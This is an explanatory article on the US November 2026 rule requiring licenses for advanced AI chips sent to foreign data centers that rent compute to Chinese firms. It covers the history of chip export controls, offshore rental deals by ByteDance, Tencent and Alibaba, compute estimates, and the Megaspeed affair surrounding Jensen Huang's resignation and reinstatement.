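# The November 2026 US rule on remote access to advanced AI chips abroad

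## How US chip export controls work and what the November rule changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), or the November rule, is a US regulation on the renting of advanced AI chips. It took effect on November 19, 2026. Under its main provision, anyone who knowingly sends advanced chips to a data center outside the United States needs a US government license if the data center supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also adds license requirements for five countries, tightens the checks that chip manufacturers must make, and repeals worldwide controls that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and nobody enforced.

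The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of commercial goods with military uses. It does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act lets BIS skip the usual step of proposing a regulation and waiting for comments. The November rule is an "interim final rule", which means it is binding immediately and BIS may revise it after the public has commented.

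### Licenses, and the three ways a chip can move

A license is BIS's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient for a particular use. Most American exports don't need one. Whether a sale does depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it. When a license is required, the chance of getting it depends heavily on BIS's review policy, which can be a "presumption of denial", where the applicant should expect a refusal, or "case-by-case review", where the outcome is open. Much of the back-and-forth over Nvidia's sales to China has been about which policy applies to which chip.

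The EAR cover three kinds of movement. If a server leaves California for Singapore, that is an export. If its owner then ships it from Singapore to Malaysia, that is a reexport. And if the Malaysian owner hands it to another company in Malaysia, or puts it to a different use there, that is an in-country transfer. US law claims authority over all of these, so an American chip stays under American rules however many times it changes hands. (The change-of-use part sounds like a technicality, but it allows BIS to regulate a data center that bought its chips for one set of customers and later starts serving another.)

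TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, but US law still covers them through the foreign direct product rule. This rule puts a foreign-made item under the EAR if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is a direct product of such technology or software. Advanced chip factories depend on American design software and machines, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced chip in the world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes a 2023 case in which BIS blacklisted a group of Chinese chip designers, and foundries anywhere in the world then needed a BIS license before delivering chips made for them. The version of the rule for AI chips now applies to every destination, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final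 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November rule does not change this.

### Control numbers and country groups

BIS classifies goods by control number, including 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers and circuit boards that contain them. Paragraph a of 3A090 covers the most powerful processors, paragraph b a weaker tier, and paragraph c high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Some servers have a different number because they also perform encryption, and BIS marks these with a ".z" so that the chip controls still apply. The data center provision of the November rule covers all of these goods except the memory, and it also covers the related software and technology.

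The US sorts export destinations into lettered groups. Country Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. Macau is not on the list, so the chip rules repeatedly add "or Macau". Groups D:1 and D:4 cover national security and missile concerns, and include much of Central Asia as well as Gulf states such as the United Arab Emirates.

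The chip controls also apply based on where a company's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, is headquartered. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba therefore counts as Chinese. If the controls were based only on geography, a Chinese company could easily avoid them by setting up a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore.

### Total processing performance

To decide which chips are "advanced", BIS uses a number it calls total processing performance, or TPP:

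TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is the basic step in the matrix arithmetic that neural networks consist of. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations. Multiplying the trillions of operations per second advertised on a datasheet by the number of bits therefore gives the same result.

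Nvidia's H200 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, and 1,979 × 8 gives 15,832 again. That is the point of including the bit length. A chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision gets no higher a score, and a manufacturer cannot lower the score by quoting a slower, more precise mode. (Where the results differ, the highest one counts. Datasheets often advertise a further doubling for "sparse" matrices, in which many entries are zero, and the calculation leaves that out.)

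TPP measures the performance of a single chip. The November rule adds up the TPP of many chips to decide when a data center is supplying a "significant" amount of computing power, and sets the threshold at 12 million.

### The controls from October 2022 to 2025

BIS began restricting AI chips as a class on October 7, 2022, when it required licenses to send them to China. 3A090 covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and had an interconnect (the link over which chips exchange data) of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon began legally offering Chinese customers the A800, which was much the same chip with the link slowed to 400 gigabytes per second.

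A year later BIS closed that gap by dropping the interconnect test and restricting any chip that exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area, according to the National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to get the same computing power. BIS also extended the license requirement to most countries in groups D:1 and D:4, and to companies anywhere in the world with Chinese parent companies. The stated aim of BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023, was to restrict China's access to technology for modernizing its military.

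Nvidia designed around this one as well. Its H20 had a TPP of 2,368, just under a threshold of 2,400, but it had high memory bandwidth, which matters a lot for running trained models.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced new controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment (BIS 2024). The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last days. The AI Diffusion Rule would have set up licensing for advanced chips worldwide. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS 2025) gave chip factories and packaging companies procedures for checking whose designs they were handling.

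The Trump administration halted exports of the H20 to China in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In May 2025, it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. After a summit with Xi Jinping that year, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20.

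### What Nvidia could sell directly to China in November 2026

The H200 was the best Nvidia chip that could go to China under US rules in November 2026. On January 15, BIS published a revised review policy in the Federal Register (2026) that moved chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The TPP limit seems to have been set with a particular product in mind, since AMD's MI325X, which BIS names alongside the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well above the limit (a B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000) and stayed under the presumption of denial.

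An exporter who wants case-by-case review has to meet a number of conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the policy came out.
- Total shipments of it to China and Macau stay at or below half of what the maker has shipped to US customers.
- The sale delays no American order and takes no factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests samples from every shipment.
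- The buyer screens its own customers, and the applicant lists any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or with parent companies there.

So BIS was already asking about rented access in January, at least for chips going to China itself.

Under the policy, case-by-case review applied only to exports from the United States, while reexports from other countries kept the presumption of denial. A chip made in Taiwan therefore had to go to the United States for testing before it could go to China, and it incurred a 25% tariff on entering the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The presumption of denial also remained for Chinese companies' facilities outside China, so by the text of the policy, a Chinese company had a better chance of getting a license for H200s in China than in a country such as Malaysia.

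As of May 11, BIS had approved 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had requested, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on November 19. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

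Chips approved by the US also needed import licenses from China, which decided on them case by case. China's government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August 2026, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, wrote that most of each company's US-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 chips each, while some 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, but those chips still needed Chinese approval to enter the mainland.

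(The 600,000 is hard to square with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. Spread over 600,000 chips that would be $4,000 apiece, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sold, or perhaps the figure is too high.)

On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that these older chips needed no further restrictions. Licensed direct sales were therefore still legal when the November rule came into force, but Nvidia was not making any. A Chinese company that wanted large amounts of American computing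 power, or access to any Blackwell chips, had to look to data centers abroad.

### The four parts of the November rule

- Data centers. Exporters need a license for advanced chips when they know that the chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies run, are exempt.
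- Five more countries. Advanced chips now need a license to go to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, meaning that chips leak onward to buyers who may not have them. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.
- Chip manufacturing. Factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a unless they can show otherwise. BIS has removed some of the ways of showing it for designers with ties to restricted countries.
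- Repeal. BIS formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

BIS calls the data center provision "a logical extension of existing controls". A company with a Chinese parent already needed a license to take possession of an advanced chip in any country, but it could still use one over a network. According to the press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the purpose is to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment.

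The press release is dated November 15, 2026. The rule's text went on public display at the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on November 16. The rule was published and took effect on November 19. The 60-day comment period closes on January 19, 2027, because the sixtieth day is a federal holiday.

### Why the text says "Super Intelligence"

In the November rule, BIS uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for what is usually called AI. President Trump ordered the change on September 29, 2026, in Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to use the new term in official documents from then on. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as the start of a new era. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence and does not change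 what current law covers. Older regulations keep their wording, so the AI Diffusion Rule keeps its name even in documents that otherwise use "SI".

In the November rule, an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip, such as the H200. "SI" stands for "superintelligence", but the rule does not use the word as AI researchers usually do, to mean a system far more capable than any human.

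## How Chinese companies rented restricted chips abroad before the rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally use Nvidia chips that it was not allowed to buy, as long as another company owned them and kept them outside China. The legal basis was a BIS letter from January 2009, when cloud computing was a young business and AI chips were not controlled.

### The 2009 and 2014 opinions

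The letter was an advisory opinion, BIS's answer to one party's question about one set of facts. The correspondent asked how the EAR applied to companies that let customers run programs on remote computers. BIS (2009) replied that the service was outside the EAR because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS added that the provider was not the exporter of any results a foreign customer took home and did not have to ask about its customers' nationality.

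Americans still needed a license to provide any service, including cloud computing, that they knew would directly help with missiles in a Group D:4 country, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that customers use online without downloading it. The foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the country. DeButts (2014), a lawyer's summary, counts this as BIS's third such opinion.

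When BIS began requiring licenses for AI chips in 2022, a company in Beijing needed one to receive an A100 but not to run a program on an A100 in Singapore, because the treatment of remote use didn't depend on how powerful the computer was. In 2023 BIS extended the requirement to companies with Chinese parents, but it still covered deliveries of chips, and a company renting remote access doesn't take delivery of any.

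### A rental, step by step

INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care, got the use of about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The Wall Street Journal traced the deal, and PC Gamer and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarize what it found:

1. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server manufacturer in Silicon Valley.
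2. Aivres sold 32 server racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 chips, which makes 2,304. This was an export, but advanced chips did not yet need a license to go to Indonesia.
3. The racks went into a data center in Jakarta, and INF Tech rented the computing power.
4. INF Tech could then send its programs and data to Jakarta over the network and get the results back. The chips stayed in Indonesia.

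Indosat bought the servers only after it had INF Tech as a client, and Aivres had helped to arrange that. So the exporter apparently knew who would use the chips before it shipped them. Under the November rule that kind of knowledge can trigger a license requirement. At the time it made no difference, because INF Tech was not on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign companies. (Inspur, a Chinese company that BIS did blacklist in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company.)

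### The larger deals

The biggest Chinese technology companies made similar deals on a much larger scale. According to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was working in March 2026 with a company called Aolani Cloud to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, or roughly 36,000 B200 chips. The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion. ByteDance wanted it for research and development outside China and to serve customers worldwide.

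Aolani was an unusual buyer for an order of that size. According to The Decoder, investors set it up in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands, and it had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025. At the time of the order, it operated about $100 million worth of hardware, so the new cluster would have been about 25 times as large by value. Tom's Hardware noted that it was unclear who was paying. This matters legally because a Chinese company that owned the chips would have needed a license even in Malaysia. Aolani said that its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim on them, and Nvidia said that the export rules allow such clouds "by design". ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

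Datasection, a Japanese company, had more than $1.2 billion in contracts with one large customer for much of its 15,000 Blackwell chips. Wccftech, quoting the Financial Times, identifies the customer as Tencent, dealing through a third party. Datasection would not confirm the name, but its announcements confirm 5,000 B200s, and 10,000 of the newer B300s for a site in Sydney, according to DIGITIMES.

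In July 2025 Datasection, a small company, agreed to buy the 5,000 B200s for $272 million for a site in Osaka, supported by a three-year contract worth $406 million, MEXC reported. The contract works out to about $3.10 per chip per hour if the chips run around the clock. It would cover the price of the chips one and a half times, though Datasection also had to pay for the building, power and staff. OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the arrangement as a loophole and not a violation of the rules then in force.

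Another Tencent deal became public only after the November rule took effect. The Financial Times reported that Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing power, has about $3 billion in leases with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent. According to the same reporting, Tencent is to get 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia (summarized in AIAIAI.FYI, *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms*, 2026).

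Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Singapore and Malaysia, in data centers owned by foreign companies, according to TechSpot's summary of another Financial Times story. That story dated the move offshore to April 2025, when Washington stopped sales of the H20, as Techzine also notes. One of Alibaba's suppliers was reportedly DAMAC, a company from the United Arab Emirates with plans in Malaysia. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, which US officials suspected of sending chips on to China, is the subject of a separate investigation.

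Most of these accounts rest on unnamed sources cited by two newspapers. Most of the chip counts describe orders or plans, so they don't show how many chips Chinese customers were using on a given day.

### How much computing power Chinese companies rented

Nobody publishes a total for the restricted chips Chinese companies rented abroad. Estimates are usually given in "H100-equivalents", meaning a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of Nvidia's H100. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

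ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the first half of 2026, estimates that remote access gave China about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. That would be more than a third of China's estimated total of 2.8 million, and more than the roughly 900,000 that Chinese manufacturers had supplied. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which used a range of possible sizes for each known or suspected overseas cluster and a multiplier for undiscovered clusters. It drew values at random many times to show how much the total could vary. The largest source of uncertainty was a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia.

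The deals with Aolani, Datasection, Nscale and Indosat total about 59,000 chips, or roughly 150,000 H100-equivalents if all of them count as B200s. That is about a seventh of ChinaTalk's median estimate. The rest of the estimate depends on the Johor cluster, less well-documented projects and the multiplier, which is a guess.

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, a second author estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors didn't compare numbers until they had finished, which is somewhat reassuring, although the second warned that both could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out. The agreement supports only the total and doesn't show how much of it was rented.

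*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a wider range, of at least 670,000 and at most 9 million H100-equivalents. American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million sold since 2022. King subtracted the share that American AI labs rent and asked how much of the rest could be serving Chinese customers. King's main conclusion was that the real number is unknown, because cloud companies do not share it with the public or, as far as King knew, with the government. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies and got no figures.

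The most recent estimate is from October 2026, by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. It attributes about 24% of Chinese AI companies' computing power to remote access and another 22% to smuggled chips, according to Jeong (2026), in *46% of China's AI computing power depends on Nvidia chips*, written for the Korean outlet iNews24. On the trend before the rule, the institute expected rented computing power to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, while China's total went from 4.6 million to 8.8 million. (One million out of 4.6 million is nearer 22% than 24%, so there is probably some rounding in the published figures.)

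Two of the estimates agree on about a million H100-equivalents but differ on the share, mainly because the institute's total is much larger and for a later date. The share seems to be between a quarter and a third, though it could be well outside that range. Some widely used statistics leave out rented chips. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks who owns the world's AI chips, notes that its totals for China exclude offshore cloud rentals.

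Distance probably didn't prevent Chinese companies from using the rented chips for large training runs. In a training run, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data center, so the connection to China hardly matters once the training data has arrived. The reports about Alibaba and ByteDance describe this kind of training. ChinaTalk suggested that the delay in sending data over long distances probably ruled out such runs. A reader who commented on the article made the more plausible argument that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

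### Attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a "know your customer" rule for cloud computing. It would have required American providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The Commerce Department never completed the rule. It would have supplied some of the data that the estimates lack, but it was aimed at American cloud companies, and Aolani, Datasection and Indosat are not American.

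BIS went further on May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In a policy statement, BIS (2025) warned that a license might be necessary in these situations:

- Someone ships advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country, or in Macau.
- A provider that already has the chips starts using them for such training.
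- An American supports such training in any way, for example by working on it under contract.

The license requirement applied only if the person also knew that the resulting model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Under the EAR, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, but a company that rented servers to ByteDance for a chatbot could still reasonably conclude that it needed no license. The statement also covered only the training of models, not the running of finished ones.

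Lawyers took the BIS statement seriously even though it was not a regulation. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) argued that it gave exporters "knowledge" of the risk, which could trigger existing license requirements. Another firm, Hughes Hubbard, expected BIS to use it as groundwork for enforcement. A&O Shearman pointed out that it mentioned cloud providers outside the United States, whereas earlier rules and guidance had referred only to American ones. BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training such models, even if they had broken no rule.

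It doesn't seem to have deterred many people. Datasection placed its order for Osaka two months later, and the Aolani project became public the following March.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Meanwhile, Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in April 2025. The bill would add "remote access" to the exports, reexports and in-country transfers that BIS can control under the Export Control Reform Act. The text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a location other than the item's. The Commerce Secretary must first determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

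The bill would let BIS write rules about rentals and penalize both customers and providers for breaking them, but it would not itself ban any rentals. BIS would have to keep two congressional committees informed but would not need their approval. Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the bill concerned users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. However, the definition covers any "foreign person", so BIS would choose the countries.

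The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 51–0, and the full House passed it 369–22 on January 12, 2026. All 22 votes against came from Republicans, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and it got no further. On December 4, 2026, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed it among legislation "on the way".

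In August 2026 BIS was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, had drawn attention to the practice. By November Chinese companies expected new restrictions and were trying to rent capacity before they arrived, three people told Reuters (*Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, AsiaOne, 2026). One major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in capacity abroad, and smaller labs were considering the same in Southeast Asia, according to *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The companies said they worried that the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would help Lawler's bill through Congress.

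### Did BIS already have the authority?

Lawler argued that BIS could not act without the bill, telling the House that "as the laws and regulations are written," export controls on physical goods do not apply to remote access. Gabe Amo of Rhode Island, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said more carefully that the law did not "explicitly" cover it. He also credited the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued under existing law, with steps against remote access. The law firm Baker McKenzie wrote that BIS had historically "not broadly regulated" remote access and that the bill would expressly expand its authority.

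The counterargument is that BIS doesn't need power over the rental if it has power over the chip. It can require a license for a shipment because of what the recipient will do with the chips, which could include renting computing power to Chinese companies. The May 2025 statement already relied on a narrow form of this idea. The 2009 opinion contains an older precedent. At that time, exporters could send certain computers abroad without a license on the condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, "either physically or computationally". BIS waived the condition for cloud services in which nobody could tell which machine a customer was using, but it did so because the condition was impractical there and did not say that it lacked the authority to impose it.

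BIS took this second route in November 2026. The license requirement applies to the export, reexport or in-country transfer of the chips, while renting them formally remains a service outside the EAR. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule considerably narrows the old position but does not "entirely upend" it.

When a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, nobody has exported anything, so a rule about shipments to foreign data centers doesn't apply. A rule under Lawler's bill could cover the rental, and the bill would also allow BIS to penalize the Chinese customer for logging in. Under the November rule, whoever ships or transfers the chips must get a license.

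## The Megaspeed affair and Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia

BIS released the November rule four days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. The resignation followed reports that Huang had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, and that US intelligence agencies believed she was working for China. (The two Huangs are not related.) US investigators also suspected Megaspeed of smuggling Nvidia chips into China. The rule's main provision restricts renting chips, which had been legal, rather than smuggling them, which was already illegal, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the affair led to the rule.

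### Who owned Megaspeed, and who used its chips

Megaspeed began as a spinoff of 7Road, a Chinese video game company, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). It has a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, and rents space for its chips in other companies' data centers. Between late 2023 and 2024, its total assets rose about 90-fold to almost $3 billion, and its revenue went from nothing to more than $294 million, according to Singapore corporate records cited in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026). Megaspeed was also an official Nvidia cloud partner, a status that brings priority access to chips, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (The Straits Times, 2026).

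The connection to 7Road matters because of the rule on ultimate parents. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, its unlicensed purchases were illegal even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. Otherwise, Megaspeed could buy chips there without a license and rent them to Chinese customers, as Aolani did. US investigators have examined Megaspeed's ownership for more than a year without announcing a conclusion.

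The press has reported less on Megaspeed's customers than on its purchases. The Information's *Nvidia Introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang for Workaround on U.S. Export Controls* cites three people who said Nvidia's sales team introduced Alibaba to Huang in 2022, months before the first US controls on AI chips. Megaspeed had no revenue until 2024, so the introduction is better evidence of her industry contacts than of who used Megaspeed's chips.

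### How many chips Megaspeed bought

News reports give several totals, which count different things:

- $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion is the value of the Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed has acquired since 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*. It includes more than 136,000 chips, wherever they ended up.
- At least $7.5 billion is the value of the chip shipments that Alice Huang's rapport with Jensen Huang made possible, according to The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang*. The headline describes these as sales to China. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion* puts the number at 240,000 chips, mostly H100s and H200s.
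- $13.3 billion is the value of Megaspeed's contracts for Nvidia hardware, from records that news outlets cited in early December 2026. The records do not establish that any of it reached China, as Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026) notes.
- $787 million is the value of 17,544 GB300 chips, a type of Blackwell, that Megaspeed imported into Malaysia in November 2025. Bloomberg found the imports in Malaysian trade records, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*.

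Of these figures, only the $7.5 billion implies large-scale smuggling. It is also more than Megaspeed's total purchases by the first count, so either The Information included chips that went through other companies or the first count is too low. Prices don't explain the gap, because the larger total works out to about $31,000 per chip and the smaller one to about $34,000 or $35,000. If 240,000 H100s and H200s did reach China, they would be roughly a twelfth of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated for the whole country.

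Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips that its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 short. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inspections had found all of the hardware where it should be. A month later it said it had checked additional warehouses that held the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips they held. Nvidia had also told Washington that it visited eight data center operators. Two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment on that.

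Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illegal exports to China, and in November 2026 that it had hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Nobody had announced criminal charges by December 1, 2026, and the claim that Megaspeed smuggled chips remains an allegation.

### The investigations from 2024

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring turned up suspicious activity, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia placed the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.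 The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, gave a less flattering account of the handover. It reported that in August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS investigators to say he had permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS. The investigators refused to meet him and forwarded the emails. Hours later, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce paused its work later that year at the Justice Department's request. Public Trust Tracker's chronology of the case, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, marks this account as an allegation. Commerce officials deny that Kessler interfered or told anyone to share information with Nvidia, according to the Taiwanese news report *Megaspeed案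 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026).

Nvidia says it has banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed since June 2025, apart from parts and replacements that Commerce allowed. This is hard to reconcile with the Malaysian records, because a shipment of 17,544 GB300s, about an eighth of all the chips in the EconoTimes count, seems too large to consist of replacements. Megaspeed may have bought the GB300s from a server manufacturer that already had stock. That November, Nvidia also told Bloomberg it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed and had been told no. A year later, Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia cloud partner.

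In Singapore's own investigation, police questioned Alice Huang in 2025 and confiscated her passport, but found insufficient evidence of a crime. They did suspect her of giving inaccurate information, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance". Megaspeed says Alice Huang left the company on August 30, 2025, and Bloomberg has reported that she is now in China.

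By then the US government was also looking at Alice Huang's relationship with Jensen Huang. Unnamed officials told the New York Times that President Trump learned of it in October 2025. They also said that a classified memo circulated before Trump's trip to China in May 2026 warned that Jensen Huang was close to a Chinese spy. Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly briefed Trump on the matter on the way there. Trump said in November that he hadn't heard about it at that point, and the government has not released the memo. 黃 wrote that as of mid-November the Justice Department had not determined whether Alice Huang was a Chinese agent. China's government denies that she was.

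### From the first reports to the resignation

The public part of the affair lasted two weeks:

- On October 29 the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had discovered the relationship and concluded that Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing.
- On November 4 the chairs of three House committees asked Jensen Huang to give them a closed briefing. One of them, Brian Mast, later said that his committee would issue a subpoena if necessary.
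- On November 8 Nvidia's board opened an investigation into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang. It also expressed confidence in him. Huang acknowledged having been unfaithful to his wife, and Trump said that Huang had told him he did not know the woman was a spy.
- On November 9 the New York Times published its account of the Commerce investigation, and Bloomberg reported the shipments to Malaysia.
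- On November 11 the New York Times reported a second relationship, with an Nvidia executive who reported to Huang, and the board met late into the night.
- On November 12 Huang resigned as chief executive and left the board.

The second relationship probably had a lot to do with Huang's resignation, since the board still supported him after the spying allegations but he resigned within a day of the report about that relationship. The board's announcement mentioned none of the allegations, according to *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia had earlier said that it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or its own secrets.

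The board appointed Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, as interim chief executive. It also chose Harvey Jones, a former head of the chip design software company Synopsys, as its first chairman.

Nvidia's shares were down more than 10% before trading opened on November 12. At the open they were down 14% according to the Associated Press, or 12% according to NBC News. By midday the loss had narrowed to about 4%, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). The company's market value fell below $4 trillion for the first time since 2025. Estimates of the value lost in the days around the resignation range from $515 billion to about $600 billion. Part of the loss was unrelated to Huang, because investors were already nervous about debt and spending across the AI industry.

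Some of the worry was about export policy. Huang had close ties to Trump, had lobbied for access to the Chinese market and had secured Trump's approval for H200 sales in January. Earlier on the day Huang resigned, JPMorgan analysts wrote that the national security concerns had raised the risk of tighter rules on shipments "directly or indirectly into China".

The board unanimously reinstated Huang on November 23, 11 days after he left the job. Trump had assured directors that Huang's return would not endanger national security. Within hours BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, citing a significant risk of diversion. In early December Attorney General Todd Blanche said that prosecutors had found no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Huang. Nvidia had by then received a subpoena, though the company was not the focus of the investigation.

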